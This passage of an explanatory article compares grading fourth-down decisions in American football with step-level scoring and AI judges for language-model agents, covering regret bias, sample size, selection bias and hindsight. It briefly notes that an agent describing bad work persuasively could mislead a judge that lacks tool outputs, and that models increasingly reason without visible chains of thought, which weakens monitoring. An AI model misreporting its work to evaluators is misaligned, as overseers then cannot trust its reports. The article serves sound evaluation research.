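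Scorers built for mathematics scored 51 to 53 per cent, hardly better than guessing, and one built for web browsing scored 49. GPT-5 reached 74.4 per cent. ToolPRM-GRPO, a small model that the researchers trained for this purpose, had the highest average, at 78.6 per cent. Its lead comes entirely from the BFCL pairs. It scored 86.4 per cent on them after training on similar pairs, while GPT-5 scored only 44.1. On the other three sources, GPT-5 averaged 84.5 per cent and ToolPRM-GRPO 76.0. The researchers had used GPT-5 to help check the labels, which may have raised its scores.

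A score below 50 per cent means the model usually chose the action labelled as wrong. In one BFCL example, a user asks an agent to copy some files into a folder. The wrong action gives the full path of each file, which looks sensible, but this copying tool works only inside the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first. When Li and colleagues used different models to choose among eight candidates, those that scored below 50 per cent on the benchmark often made the agent perform worse than it did without a scorer.

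### Finding the decisive error

When a run fails, a developer usually wants to know which step caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a *decisive error* as a mistake that, if corrected, would turn the failure into a success. Earlier steps stay the same, and later steps change as needed to be correct. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. The definition resembles regret, but it assumes that everything after the correction goes right, so it favours early mistakes, even ones the system could easily have repaired.

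Their data set, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together, such as one that browses the web and another that reads files. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes each, and were unsure of between 15 and 30 per cent of their first answers. Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the error in three ways: reading the whole record at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the record it judged to contain the error.

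Reading the whole record worked best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5 per cent accuracy. Going step by step worked best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. The average hides a difference between two kinds of system:

| Exact step found (per cent) | Systems designed by an algorithm, at most 10 steps | Hand-built system, up to 130 steps |
|---|---|---|
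| Guessing | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, step by step, knowing the right answer to the task | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o, step by step, not knowing it | 15.3 | 8.8 |

In the short runs, GPT-4o did worse than guessing unless it was given the right answer to the task. In the longest runs, of 93 steps or more, all three methods found almost no decisive errors. Reading the whole record located the error to within five steps 43 per cent of the time in the hand-built system, which might still save a developer some work. The methods were more useful when their results were pooled across runs, since all three correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors.

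GPT-4o is an old model, and the stronger results on AgentProcessBench suggest that newer ones are better at this. The two tests are not directly comparable, because AgentProcessBench has mostly shorter runs and gives credit for recognising that a run contains no mistakes. Oh and colleagues tried progress advantage on Who&When, taking the step with the lowest score as the decisive error. On the hand-built system, progress advantage did almost as well as AgenTracer, a model that other researchers trained specifically for this task.

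### What step scores add to the result

The result of a run is not enough to tell which of its steps were correct. In AgentProcessBench, between 4 and 14 per cent of the steps in successful runs were wrong, depending on the type of task, and between 26 and 64 per cent of the steps in failed runs were correct. Accurate step scores would therefore add information about a run beyond its result.

Many current scorers are not accurate enough to do so. A scorer that marked every step of a successful run as correct and every step of a failed run as wrong would match about 66 per cent of the human labels. This estimate uses the proportions that Fan and colleagues report and again gives the four types of task equal weight. Ten of the 11 open models they tested did worse, although the models could read every step. The nine commercial models did better, matching between 70 and 82 per cent of the labels.

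Fan and colleagues also tested whether step scores help when the result is unknown and a model has to predict it. The questions came from GAIA, a set of research tasks, and each scoring model chose one of eight attempts at each question. It chose by its prediction of the result, by the share of steps it approved, or by both. When it used both, the step scores decided between the attempts it expected to succeed. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the chosen attempt was right.

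| Scoring model | Predicted result | Share of approved steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 37.7 | 47.2 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3 30B, extended reasoning | 35.9 | 49.1 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, extended reasoning | 56.6 | 54.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6 | 54.7 | 58.5 |

Adding step scores to the predicted result helped all five models. But the percentages are all multiples of 1/53, which suggests that there were only 53 questions and that each model gained between one and eight correct answers. The comparison also favours step scores, because the method without them took the first attempt that the model expected to succeed. Almost any sensible way of choosing among those attempts might have helped. Taking the most common answer among the eight attempts, without any scorer, was right 49.1 per cent of the time, as often as DeepSeek-V3.2 with both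 kinds of score.

When the result is already known, step scores cannot improve the choice between a success and a failure, but they are useful for distinguishing between successes. In the mathematics experiments, systems trained on final answers reached about as many right answers as systems trained on individual steps, but more often by faulty reasoning. A scorer that approves too many steps is weakest at distinguishing between successes, because this requires rejecting mistaken steps in runs that ended well.

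## Errors from having too few independent results

A value model can be wrong because it is fitted to too few independent results. Brill and colleagues fitted their fourth-down model to 229,635 first-down plays from 4,101 games. All the plays in a game share one result, so the model had only one independent result for about every 56 plays.

Suppose 100 games each contain five plays in nearly the same state, with the same team in possession and an even chance of winning. If the 500 plays had independent results, the share of wins would have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Because each set of five shares a result, the standard error is 5 points, the same as for 100 independent plays. Extra plays from the same game help when they come from different states, since they show how the chance of winning changes with time and field position. The data therefore contain more information than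 4,101 independent plays would, but less than 229,635 would.

### A toy game with known probabilities

To find out how much less, Brill and colleagues invented a game simple enough to calculate the true chance of winning in every state. The ball starts in the middle of a very short field, and each play moves it one step left or right with equal probability. When it reaches either end, one team scores a point and the ball returns to the middle. The team ahead after 56 plays wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The researchers simulated 4,101 games, fitted the kind of tree model that Baldwin uses, and compared its estimates with the true probabilities. They repeated this 100 times.

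The *effective sample size* is the number of independent plays that would make the model as accurate as the actual plays do. For 4,101 complete games, it was about 128,000 plays, or 56 per cent of the actual number. Keeping only one play from each game makes all the plays independent, but it gave much worse estimates because it discarded most of the data.

With half as many games, the effective sample was only 31 per cent of the plays, and with twice as many it was 84 per cent. Each doubling of the number of games roughly tripled the effective sample. Analysts who kept only the latest eight of 16 seasons, because teams now play differently, would therefore be left with little more than a quarter of the information. These percentages are approximate because they depend on curves that the researchers fitted to the simulated errors. Real football has far more states than the toy game, and the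 researchers expect its effective sample to be a smaller share of the plays.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Analysts often measure this kind of uncertainty with the *bootstrap*. They draw a new data set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and refit the model to it. They repeat this many times, and the spread of the estimates for a state shows how much they depend on which games happened to be in the data. Brill and colleagues refitted the toy model 101 times and dropped the five lowest and five highest estimates for each state. The remaining estimates should span a 90 per cent interval, one that contains the true probability 90 per cent of the time.

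| What each new data set contains | Intervals containing the truth (per cent) | Average width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly drawn plays | 60 | 2.7 |
| Randomly drawn games | 71 | 3.6 |
| Randomly drawn games, then random plays from each | 76 | 4.2 |
| The same, with only 35 per cent as many games | 90 | 6.3 |

Resampling single plays gives the worst intervals because it treats plays from the same game as independent. Resampling whole games also gives intervals that are too narrow, because every new data set reuses the old games. Using fewer games in each new data set widened the intervals until they covered the true chance of winning 90 per cent of the time on average. Even then, coverage was only about 85 per cent when the true chance was near 30 or 70 per cent, where a game is still competitive and decisions matter.

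The researchers found the 35 per cent figure by checking the intervals against the true probabilities, which nobody can do for real football. They suggest tuning the intervals on a realistic football simulator, but an analyst they know took eight months to build one.

### Which fourth downs an analyst can grade

An error that changes every option's win probability by the same amount doesn't affect their ranking. For real fourth downs, Brill and colleagues therefore measured how often the recommendation changed. They refitted the model 101 times, each time on randomly drawn games and randomly drawn drives within those games. They called the original recommendation confident if at least 83 per cent of the refitted models agreed with it, and uncertain if fewer than 67 per cent did.

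For the 2018 to 2022 seasons, only 48 per cent of recommendations were confident, and 27 per cent were uncertain. In Frankfurt, going for it was the better choice in just 56 per cent of the refitted models, although Baldwin's chart had shown a gain of 3.6 points and labelled the choice strong.

A large estimated gain can still be uncertain. In one 2022 game, a field goal by the Chicago Bears looked 4.2 points better than going for it, but going for it came out ahead in 40 per cent of the refitted models. In another, a punt by the Baltimore Ravens looked only 1.3 points better, with an interval from 0 to 3, but punting came out ahead in most of the refitted models. Brill and colleagues were confident in about a fifth of all recommendations with an estimated gain below one point, and such small gains can add up over a season.

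They say analysts should not fault a coach for a choice on an uncertain play, however large the estimated loss, because the loss may be noise. They would grade coaches only on plays where analysts can be confident which choice was better, and perhaps on those in between. On the confident plays, coaches chose correctly 91 per cent of the time when they should have kicked, but only 49 per cent when they should have gone for it.

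Some of that gap could be noise. If two options are exactly equal, and the bootstrap measures the error correctly, at least 83 per cent of the refits will still favour the same option about a third of the time. A coach who always kicks will then look right or wrong depending on which option the error favours. Grading more plays does not reliably average this out, because the same model grades all of them and repeats its errors in similar states. But Romer found the same caution in earlier seasons with a different method. Brill and colleagues also note that the success rate has not fallen as teams have gone for it more often, which suggests that coaches had been passing up good chances.

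### Why measured regret is too high

To measure regret, an evaluator has to identify the best option from noisy estimates. The option that looks best is often one whose value the model overestimates, so even a perfect decision maker will appear to have some regret.

Suppose two options are exactly equal, so that neither choice has any true regret. Let D be the estimated value of the option the coach rejected minus the estimated value of the one he chose. D averages zero, and suppose its errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. When D is positive, the rejected option looks better and the measured regret is D. When D is negative, the chosen option looks better and the measured regret is zero. The positive errors count and the negative ones do not, so the average is

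average false regret = E[max(0, D)] = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

The interval of −4 to +5 for the Frankfurt decision implies a standard deviation (σ) of about 2.7 points. With that σ, the average false regret for two equally good options would be about 1.1 points, as much as the regret measured for Belichick's field goal.

The bias is smaller when the options are further apart. If one option is truly 2.7 points better, with the same σ, a coach who chooses it has an average measured regret of 0.2 points. A coach who chooses the other option averages 2.9, which is also 0.2 too high. The bias therefore largely cancels in a comparison of two coaches who faced equally close decisions, but not if one had many close calls and the other had mostly easy ones.

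Advantage does not have this bias, because it compares the choice with a weighted average of the options. If the estimates for the individual options are right on average, so is their weighted average, and errors in opposite directions can cancel.

Brill and colleagues recommend grading only the plays where the estimate clearly favours one choice. This prevents many coaches from being wrongly blamed, but it exaggerates the size of the mistakes that remain. Suppose going for it is truly 2.7 points better and the standard error is also 2.7. The estimates that favour going for it strongly enough to pass the 83 per cent threshold then average about 4.8 points. Passing the threshold is therefore better evidence that a choice was wrong than of how large the mistake was.

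Decision analysts call this effect the *optimizer's curse*, a term that *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) traces to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect a result worse than that estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. The effect grows with the number of options. If N options are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation s, the highest estimate is too high by s × m(N) on average, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses this formula for bidders who all value the same item. The value of m(N) is 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.42 for eight.

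Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, has the same bias. It estimates the value of an action as the reward plus the highest estimated value available in the next state. If that highest value is an overestimate, the error passes back to earlier states. In *Gated-BEPO*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated household tasks with a method much like GRAFT, using groups of only eight runs. The agents succeeded 90.4 per cent of the time when each state took the average value of what followed, compared with 65.4 per cent when it took the highest value. The bias is a likely cause of the difference, but taking the highest value also assumes that the agent will perform better than it usually does, which could also contribute.

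One remedy is to split the data, using one half to pick the best option and the other half to measure how much better it is. For two equal options, the measured gap then averages zero. Double Q-learning works in a similar way, with two sets of estimates. But the option picked using only half the data may be the wrong one, so this method tends to understate regret. It can also fail if the model is wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a model that is accurate for common cases but badly overestimates an option with little data. Both halves of the data lead to the same overestimate, so none of the estimated gain is real.

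An evaluator can also calculate how large a gap noise alone would produce. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, tested 36 alternative prompts for a language model that detects toxic comments, scoring each prompt by its accuracy on whichever group of comments it handled worst. The best prompt beat the original by 1.9 points, but resampling the test comments showed that the best of 36 would gain 2.7 points on average even if none was truly better. An evaluator could calculate a similar baseline for regret and report only the regret above it.

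### How many rollouts a step needs

Records of AI agents, like football records, contain many decisions for each result. A thousand runs of 50 steps contain 50,000 steps but only 1,000 results. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also found that errors tend to cluster within runs, based on real runs from four models. Accurate probabilities for single steps therefore do not give an accurate probability for the whole run. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 35 per cent when errors are independent, but 90 per cent when they always occur together. The paper also found that pooling all the steps could hide overconfidence late in a run.

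Fresh rollouts from a state avoid the problem of shared results, because each has its own ending. But evaluators can seldom afford many. For a success rate p and n rollouts,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With eight rollouts, the number that Math-Shepherd used for each line of a solution, and a success rate of 50 per cent, this is 18 percentage points. The error in the difference between two actions is larger by a factor of √2. In percentage points:

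| Rollouts per action | Standard error of one action's value | Standard error of the difference | Average false regret for two equal actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 | 25 | 10 |
| 16 | 12.5 | 18 | 7 |
| 100 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 800 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1 |

If the success rates of two actions differ by 5 percentage points, the evaluator needs about 800 rollouts of each action before the gap is twice its standard error. Comparing two actions at each step of a 50-step run would then take 80,000 rollouts. Even so, the measured gap would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that to four times in five would take about 1,600 rollouts of each action. Fewer rollouts are enough when success rates are high. For example, separating rates of 90 and 95 per cent at two standard errors takes about 220 rollouts of each action.

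More options make the bias in regret worse. If an agent has eight equally good actions and the evaluator tries each one eight times, the best-looking action will seem about 25 points better than it is. The agent will appear to have made a serious mistake at every step, whatever it does.

An evaluator who only wants an average grade for the agent needs far fewer rollouts per decision. With eight fresh rollouts of each of two actions, the standard error of the difference is 25 points for a single decision but only 2.5 for the average over 100 decisions. Averaging works for advantage because the errors at different steps are independent and cancel. It does not work for regret, because even if all the actions were equal, the average measured regret over the 100 decisions would still be about 10 points.

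### Step scores with an estimate of reliability

Most process reward models give each step a single number, which doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that only the order of the scores matters when picking the best of several solutions. A developer needs accurate probabilities when using the scores to monitor safety or to decide how much computation to use.

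Training on soft labels, which are the rollouts' success rates, keeps some of this information. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) does this and treats success rates near 50 per cent as uncertain. But four successes in eight rollouts and 400 in 800 both give a rate of 50 per cent, though the second estimate has a tenth of the standard error.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, keep the counts. Their scorer, BetaPRM, predicts a range of plausible success rates for each step, in the form of a beta distribution with mean μ and concentration κ. The training data record how many of 16 rollouts succeeded, and the scorer learns to make the observed counts likely. The standard deviation of its estimate is

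√(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

A step with a mean of 50 per cent has a standard deviation of 22 points if κ is 4, and 5 points if κ is 99.

The researchers used BetaPRM to choose among 16 solutions to mathematics problems with images, marking down solutions that had many uncertain steps. Its choices were correct 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more often, on average, than a standard scorer's, depending on the model trained as the scorer. The two methods were about equally good at finding wrong steps. The researchers also used BetaPRM to stop generating solutions once the leading solution's lowest plausible score was above every other solution's highest. This cut generated text by 17 to 34 per cent and slightly raised accuracy. When they replaced the learned reliability, κ, with a guess based on the score alone, accuracy fell in all eight comparisons, so κ carries extra information. That makes it useful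 for choosing solutions, but doesn't establish that a 90 per cent range would contain the true success rate 90 per cent of the time.

A reliability estimate based on rollouts also gives little information about a scorer trained on the wrong model's rollouts. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the scorer's own error from the error that arises when a stronger model produced the training rollouts. The second error makes the scorer overrate a weaker model's steps, and collecting more rollouts from the stronger model would not remove it.

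For agents, researchers have mostly dealt with noise by shrinking step grades towards zero. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, found that with few runs, rare actions that happen to precede a success get far too much credit. Their method therefore shrinks grades that rest on few cases. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, derive the amount of shrinkage that gives the smallest average squared error:

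weight = variance due to the choice of action / total variance of the results

Suppose an agent chooses equally often between an action that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The choice accounts for 0.01 of the total variance of 0.25 in outcomes. A grade based on a single run should therefore give the observed result a weight of 0.04, which shrinks the grade by 96 per cent towards the average. If the evaluator averages eight rollouts of each action, the weight rises to about 0.25.

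In one AdaStep example, a shopping agent correctly selects the requested flavour in two successful runs, one taking 8 steps and the other 23. An existing method graded the same click +3.33 in the short run and −1.51 in the long one. AdaStep changed these grades to 1.07 and 0.35. The researchers also compared grades from 3,666 groups of matching states with advantages estimated from separate runs, and AdaStep's grades had the smallest error of the methods tested. This is more direct evidence about the grades than the success of agents trained on them.

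Some methods give a step no grade of its own when there is too little evidence, much like the rule for uncertain fourth downs. Yan and colleagues use a step grade only if their runs went from the same state to at least two different next states, since otherwise there is nothing to compare. Other steps get only the grade for the whole run. In a simulated online shop, agents trained with step grades everywhere succeeded 66.4 per cent of the time, while agents trained with this restriction succeeded 73.8 per cent of the time. But requiring three different next states instead of two cut the complete method's success rate from 75.9 to 66.8 per cent. These experiments used a single training seed.

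When Wang and colleagues had too little data to calculate their weight, however, keeping the step grade at full strength worked better than dropping it. Success rates were 82.4 per cent with the grade and 80.1 per cent without it in the shop, and 97.6 and 92.2 per cent on household tasks. A noisy grade can still help in training, where its errors may cancel over thousands of updates. Someone judging a single decision can't average out the errors, so the case for withholding the grade is stronger there.

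## Errors from what the evaluator does not see

An evaluator with plenty of results can still grade decisions wrongly if the records leave out something the decision-maker saw. Official football records round the distance to a first down to whole yards. A coach can see whether his team needs six inches or nearly two yards, but both appear in the records as "fourth-and-1".

### Fourth and nearly two

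In *What was lost?* (2019), Yam and Lopez estimated the 0.4 wins a season by comparing teams that kicked on fourth down with similar teams that went for it. In *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior* (2019), Lopez checked that result against position data, which chips in NFL players' shoulder pads and in the ball have recorded about ten times a second since 2016. He used the ball's position to calculate the exact distance needed on fourth downs from 2017 to 2019.

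On plays recorded as fourth-and-1, teams that went for it typically needed 0.70 yards, and teams that kicked typically needed 0.98. Teams went for it about 70 per cent of the time when they had only inches to gain, but about 30 per cent of the time when they had nearly two yards to gain, and their success rate fell from 79 to 55 per cent. Earlier analysts had assumed that the teams that kicked would have succeeded as often as the teams that went for it, although the teams that kicked typically had further to go.

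Lopez repeated the 2019 analysis on the new seasons, once with the rounded distance and once with the exact one:

| | Rounded distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in win probability if a kicking team had gone for it (percentage points) | 3.8 (95% interval 2.6 to 4.9) | 2.2 (0.6 to 3.4) |
| Extra wins per team per season | 0.35 | 0.22 |

About 40 per cent of the estimated gain had come from the rounding.

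### Why matching made the hidden difference larger

Yam and Lopez had tried to make the comparison fair by using 17 recorded variables, including field position, score and time, to estimate how likely each team was to go for it, then comparing teams with similar estimates. But Lopez found that at almost every level of this estimate, the hidden difference in distance was larger than the overall 0.28 yards. Among teams with a low estimated chance of going for it, those that did were more than half a yard closer than those that kicked.

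Coaches act on both recorded and unrecorded reasons. When two coaches in the same recorded situation choose differently, the recorded reasons cannot explain the difference, so the unrecorded ones must explain more of it. An invented example with 400 fourth-and-1 plays shows the effect. Half the plays have a short distance to gain and a 79 per cent chance of success, and half have a long distance and a 55 per cent chance. The recorded situation favours going for it in half of each group. Coaches always go for it when both the situation and the distance favour it, sometimes when only one does, and never when neither does.

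| Recorded situation | Attempts | Kicks | Success rate of attempts (per cent) | Rate the kicking teams would have had (per cent) | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours going for it | 100 short, 60 long | 0 short, 40 long | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Favours kicking | 40 short, 0 long | 60 short, 100 long | 79 | 64 | 15 |
| All plays together | 140 short, 60 long | 60 short, 140 long | 71.8 | 62.2 | 9.6 |

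An analyst who ignores the recorded situation overestimates the kicking teams' chances by 9.6 points, while one who compares only teams in the same recorded situation overestimates them by 15. Health researchers call this effect "squeezing the balloon". Matching is still worthwhile when the recorded variables themselves affect success, because it removes the distortion they cause. In this example they don't affect success, so matching only increases the error.

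### Private knowledge and selection

The rounding causes two errors. The first occurs because the coach knows the distance more precisely than the evaluator does. Suppose going for it is right whenever the chance of success is above 60 per cent. The average chance across all 400 plays is 67 per cent, so an evaluator who sees only "fourth-and-1" recommends going for it every time. A coach who goes for it on the short ones and kicks on the long ones is right every time, but the evaluator faults every kick. The evaluator would make this error even if the 67 per cent were known exactly.

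The other error is selection bias, which makes the average itself wrong. The evaluator observes success only where teams tried, and so gets a success rate of 71.8 per cent instead of 67. More games would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 67.

Selection can bias the record of fourth-down attempts even when coaches act only on what everyone can see, such as the score. Teams that are behind go for it more often, as Yam told Inside Science, and they are more likely to be the weaker team. The record of attempts therefore contains too many weak teams. Romer largely avoided selection by using third downs, when nearly every team tries to gain the needed yards, but rounded distances could still hide what a coach knew.

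Daly-Grafstein, in *Correcting for preferential bias in NFL fourth-down decision making*, found that selection biased fourth-down success rates in both directions in the 2014 to 2021 seasons. Better teams are more likely to go for it when they have other reasonable options, which makes the success rate on short fourth downs look too high. Teams forced to go for it by the game situation are more likely to be poor ones, so the rate on long fourth downs looks too low. These biases might cancel at middle distances. A research note from Wharton gives nearly equal raw success rates with five yards to go, 42.7 per cent on fourth down and 43.4 per cent on third down.

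Daly-Grafstein corrected for this with a Heckman selection model, which Adams (2006) had used earlier in *Estimating the Value of "Going For It" (When No One Does)*. The model has one equation for whether a team goes for it and another for whether it succeeds, and estimates how strongly the unexplained parts of the two are correlated. A positive correlation means teams tend to go for it when their chances are better than the records suggest. The correction depends on assumptions about the form of that correlation, because nobody can observe whether teams would have succeeded when they didn't go for it.

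Even when distances are exact, tracking data omit the play the coach called, whether the quarterback changed it, and whether a receiver ran the wrong route. An analyst who sees a failed pass may therefore blame the coach for a player's choice. Missing information also affects the common advice to pass more often. Passes gain more than runs on average, but coaches choose when to pass based partly on the quarterback's health and the defenders' formation. Lopez points out that the average therefore does not show that the teams that ran would have done better by passing.

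The correction weakened the case for going for it, but the corrected gain of 2.2 points is still reliably above zero, given the variables Lopez had. Even with nearly two yards to gain, teams that tried succeeded about 55 per cent of the time, above Burke's break-even rate of 43 per cent in Indianapolis. Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, took account of the work on rounding and selection and still concluded that coaches were too cautious.

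### What the evaluator of an AI agent can see

A developer can save every word an AI agent read before it acted, whereas nobody can record everything a coach notices. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* that comparing actions taken from the same full history removes selection bias. With the history fixed, only the random sampling of the agent's output decides which action it takes. That randomness is unrelated to how hard the task is, so the comparison is as fair as a randomised trial. The proof assumes that the environment responds reproducibly, and the comparison needs an agent that sometimes takes each action. The comparison fails if the agent's software drops or summarises earlier history, because the evaluator may then not know what the agent saw.

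Evaluators often work from less than the full record. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) tested how this affects their judgments, using about 2,200 cases from four sets of agent runs. The cases covered correctness, safety and comparisons between runs. Seven language models judged each case from the original record, from a version with part of the evidence hidden, and from a version with that evidence restored. The table counts only judgments that were correct with the original record. A judgment was lost if the model got the case wrong or gave no usable verdict when given one of the other versions.

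| What the shortened record hid | Correct judgments lost (per cent) | Lost judgments recovered after restoring the evidence (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| The separate operations within a combined action | 31.0 | 87.9 |
| The work of a second agent, except its final answer | 30.9 | 86.9 |
| An earlier part of the run | 20.3 | 79.8 |

Overall, restoring the evidence recovered 85.5 per cent of the lost judgments. But some of the losses came from judges that gave inconsistent answers on the same record. In a smaller test with two of the models, asking again with the same shortened record recovered 23 to 33 per cent of the lost judgments, while restoring the exact evidence recovered 74 to 83 per cent. The loss rates also leave out judgments that changed from wrong to right, so the net loss of accuracy may be smaller.

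How a judge fails also matters, because no grade is usually better than a wrong one. When the record hid separate operations, models that answered directly lost 16 per cent of their correct judgments, nearly all by giving a wrong verdict. Models that first had to list their evidence lost 35 per cent, but in more than two-thirds of those cases they gave no verdict.

A judge may also grade an action it cannot see. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, examined software that turned agents' records into text for AI judges. The software had left out every tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps to be judged were blank, yet all the automatic checks had passed. For every blank step, Claude Opus 5 declined to answer in at least one of two tries when the text it was given ended at that step. GPT-5.6 Luna marked blank steps as errors about equally often whether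 human experts had called them wrong (20 of 26) or correct (22 of 27).

Hiding tool outputs from a judge can matter less than hiding the tool calls. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI judges rate 1,255 runs in which agents wrote tests to detect software bugs. They compared the ratings with a hidden standard that required the agent's test to fail on the faulty program, pass once the real fix was in place, and still fail after an unrelated change. The main judge, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.728 with the tool outputs and 0.718 without them, though the uncertainty allows for a loss of up to 0.07. The AUROC of a 14-billion-parameter model fell by 0.047. Without the outputs, a judge has to rely on the agent's account of its work, so an agent that describes bad work well could mislead it.

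The evaluator may also lack the agent's reasoning. If the agent can still read its earlier reasoning at the next step, that reasoning is part of the state, and an evaluator without it is valuing a different state. Reasoning can also explain an action that looks pointless, such as opening a file to rule out one cause of a fault. This evidence is becoming scarcer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

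### When the evaluator knows how it turned out

Extra information can also mislead an evaluator. People rate the same decision lower after a bad result, and AI judges can behave similarly. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge inspected a database after an agent had moved 200 rows of data. It confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the run 0.99. When it also received a false warning from a supposed expert, it still confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived but scored the run 0.70 and failed it.

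True information about the result also changes scores. In the bug-test experiment, Yan and colleagues told the main judge whether each agent's test had run and had failed on the faulty program. Every test that met the hidden standard had done both, but only 29 per cent of the tests that did both met the standard. With this information, the judge's AUROC on the same runs rose from 0.728 to 0.831. An evaluator who saw only the higher figure could wrongly conclude that the judge had assessed the agent's work better, when it had simply been given information about the result.

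Hiding the verdict from the judge made its score only slightly less useful for prediction, because the evaluator could add the verdict back later. A prediction based on the verdict and the cost of the run improved by 0.050 when the researchers added the score from the judge that had not seen the verdict, and by 0.056 when they added the score from the judge that had.

Seeing later steps can influence a judge even if nobody tells it the result. He et al. asked a judge model which step mattered most in 70 runs where an agent searched for the files that needed changing. They kept the judge model and its instructions the same and varied only whether it could see what happened after the step it was judging. When it could see the later steps, the judge chose a later step in 59 runs, the same step in ten and an earlier step in one. The average shift was about half the length of the run. Two other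 judges showed similar shifts in a smaller test.

This shows that hindsight changes the grades, but not that the grades without hindsight are more accurate. He and colleagues tried to find out which steps mattered by replaying runs from 190 points. After 1,901 replays, none of the estimated effects was reliably different from zero once they corrected for the number of tests.

Hindsight can also improve a grade. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, studied JEV, a model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. In one run, an agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent put the mug in cold, took it out, heated it and put it back. Given only the history up to each action, JEV gave 0.79 to putting the cold mug in the cabinet and 0.20 to opening the microwave. After seeing the whole run, it gave the two actions 0.60 and 0.76.

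The task asked for a heated mug from the start, so the later steps helped JEV identify something the agent could have worked out at the time. Marking an agent down for following a sensible link to a missing page is different, because it relies on a fact the agent did not have.

Liu and colleagues trained small agents on JEV's scores to measure how much worse the agents perform when the later steps are hidden from JEV. They asked JEV either whether the task would succeed after an action or whether the action had helped. They never gave JEV the official result, though it is often obvious from the whole run. The figures are success rates in per cent, and the figures for training without step scores come from an earlier paper.

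| What JEV saw and was asked | Household tasks | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| No step scores | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| History only: will the task succeed? | 79.0 | 67.7 |
| History only: did the action help? | 78.3 | 66.6 |
| Whole run: will the task succeed? | 69.3 | 68.3 |
| Whole run: did the action help? | 82.9 | 71.4 |

Hiding the later steps from the judge lowered the trained agents' success by about five percentage points when the judge was asked whether an action had helped. When it was asked whether the task would succeed, hiding them made little difference on shopping tasks and raised success by almost ten points on household tasks. A judge that has seen how the task ended can give the same answer to this second question at every step. When asked whether the task would succeed, JEV scored useful actions only 0.05 higher than actions that did nothing, compared with 0.36 higher when asked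 whether each action had helped.

Faulty records can make hindsight look more useful than it is. When the tool calls were missing from the records, Claude Opus 5 flagged 2 of 30 wrong steps if it saw the run only up to that step, and 17 if it saw the whole run. After Xia and colleagues restored the calls, it flagged 20 and 22, respectively. The later steps had helped mostly by making up for the missing calls.

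With the calls restored, showing judges the rest of the run mainly reduced false alarms. Across five judges and the same 30 runs, the number of correct steps flagged as errors fell from 34 to 17 out of 150 judgments, while the number of wrong steps flagged fell from 99 to 92. This comparison favours judging with the full run visible, because the human experts who labelled the steps had also seen the complete runs.

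## Whose later play and whose goal the value assumes

An evaluator cannot value a state without assuming who will make the later decisions and what counts as a good result, even with complete records and plenty of outcomes. For example, a chess position that is a draw with perfect play may be very hard for a beginner to hold, and a field goal that wins one game is useless in another.

### Average teams and strong teams

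Football models usually assume that two average teams will play the rest of the game, but their data contain too many plays by strong teams. *Moving from Machine Learning to Statistics*, a 2024 paper on expected points by Brill, Wyner and two others, compares teams that bookmakers expected to win by more than three points with teams they expected to lose by more than three. Each such favourite plays one such underdog, yet the favourites ran 32 per cent of all plays and the underdogs 26 per cent. The favourites also scored 0.7 points more per drive (one team's spell with the ball). A model fitted to all the plays therefore describes an offence that is slightly better than average.

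The effect on the overall average is small. If evenly matched teams score halfway between the other two groups, the extra plays by favourites raise the average by only about 0.02 points per drive. Applying the average to one team is a bigger error, because by the same figures a favourite scores about 0.35 points per drive more than an evenly matched team. The paper corrects for this by including the point spread in the model and setting it to zero to get the value for average teams. An analyst grading a particular coach could instead enter the spread for that coach's team.

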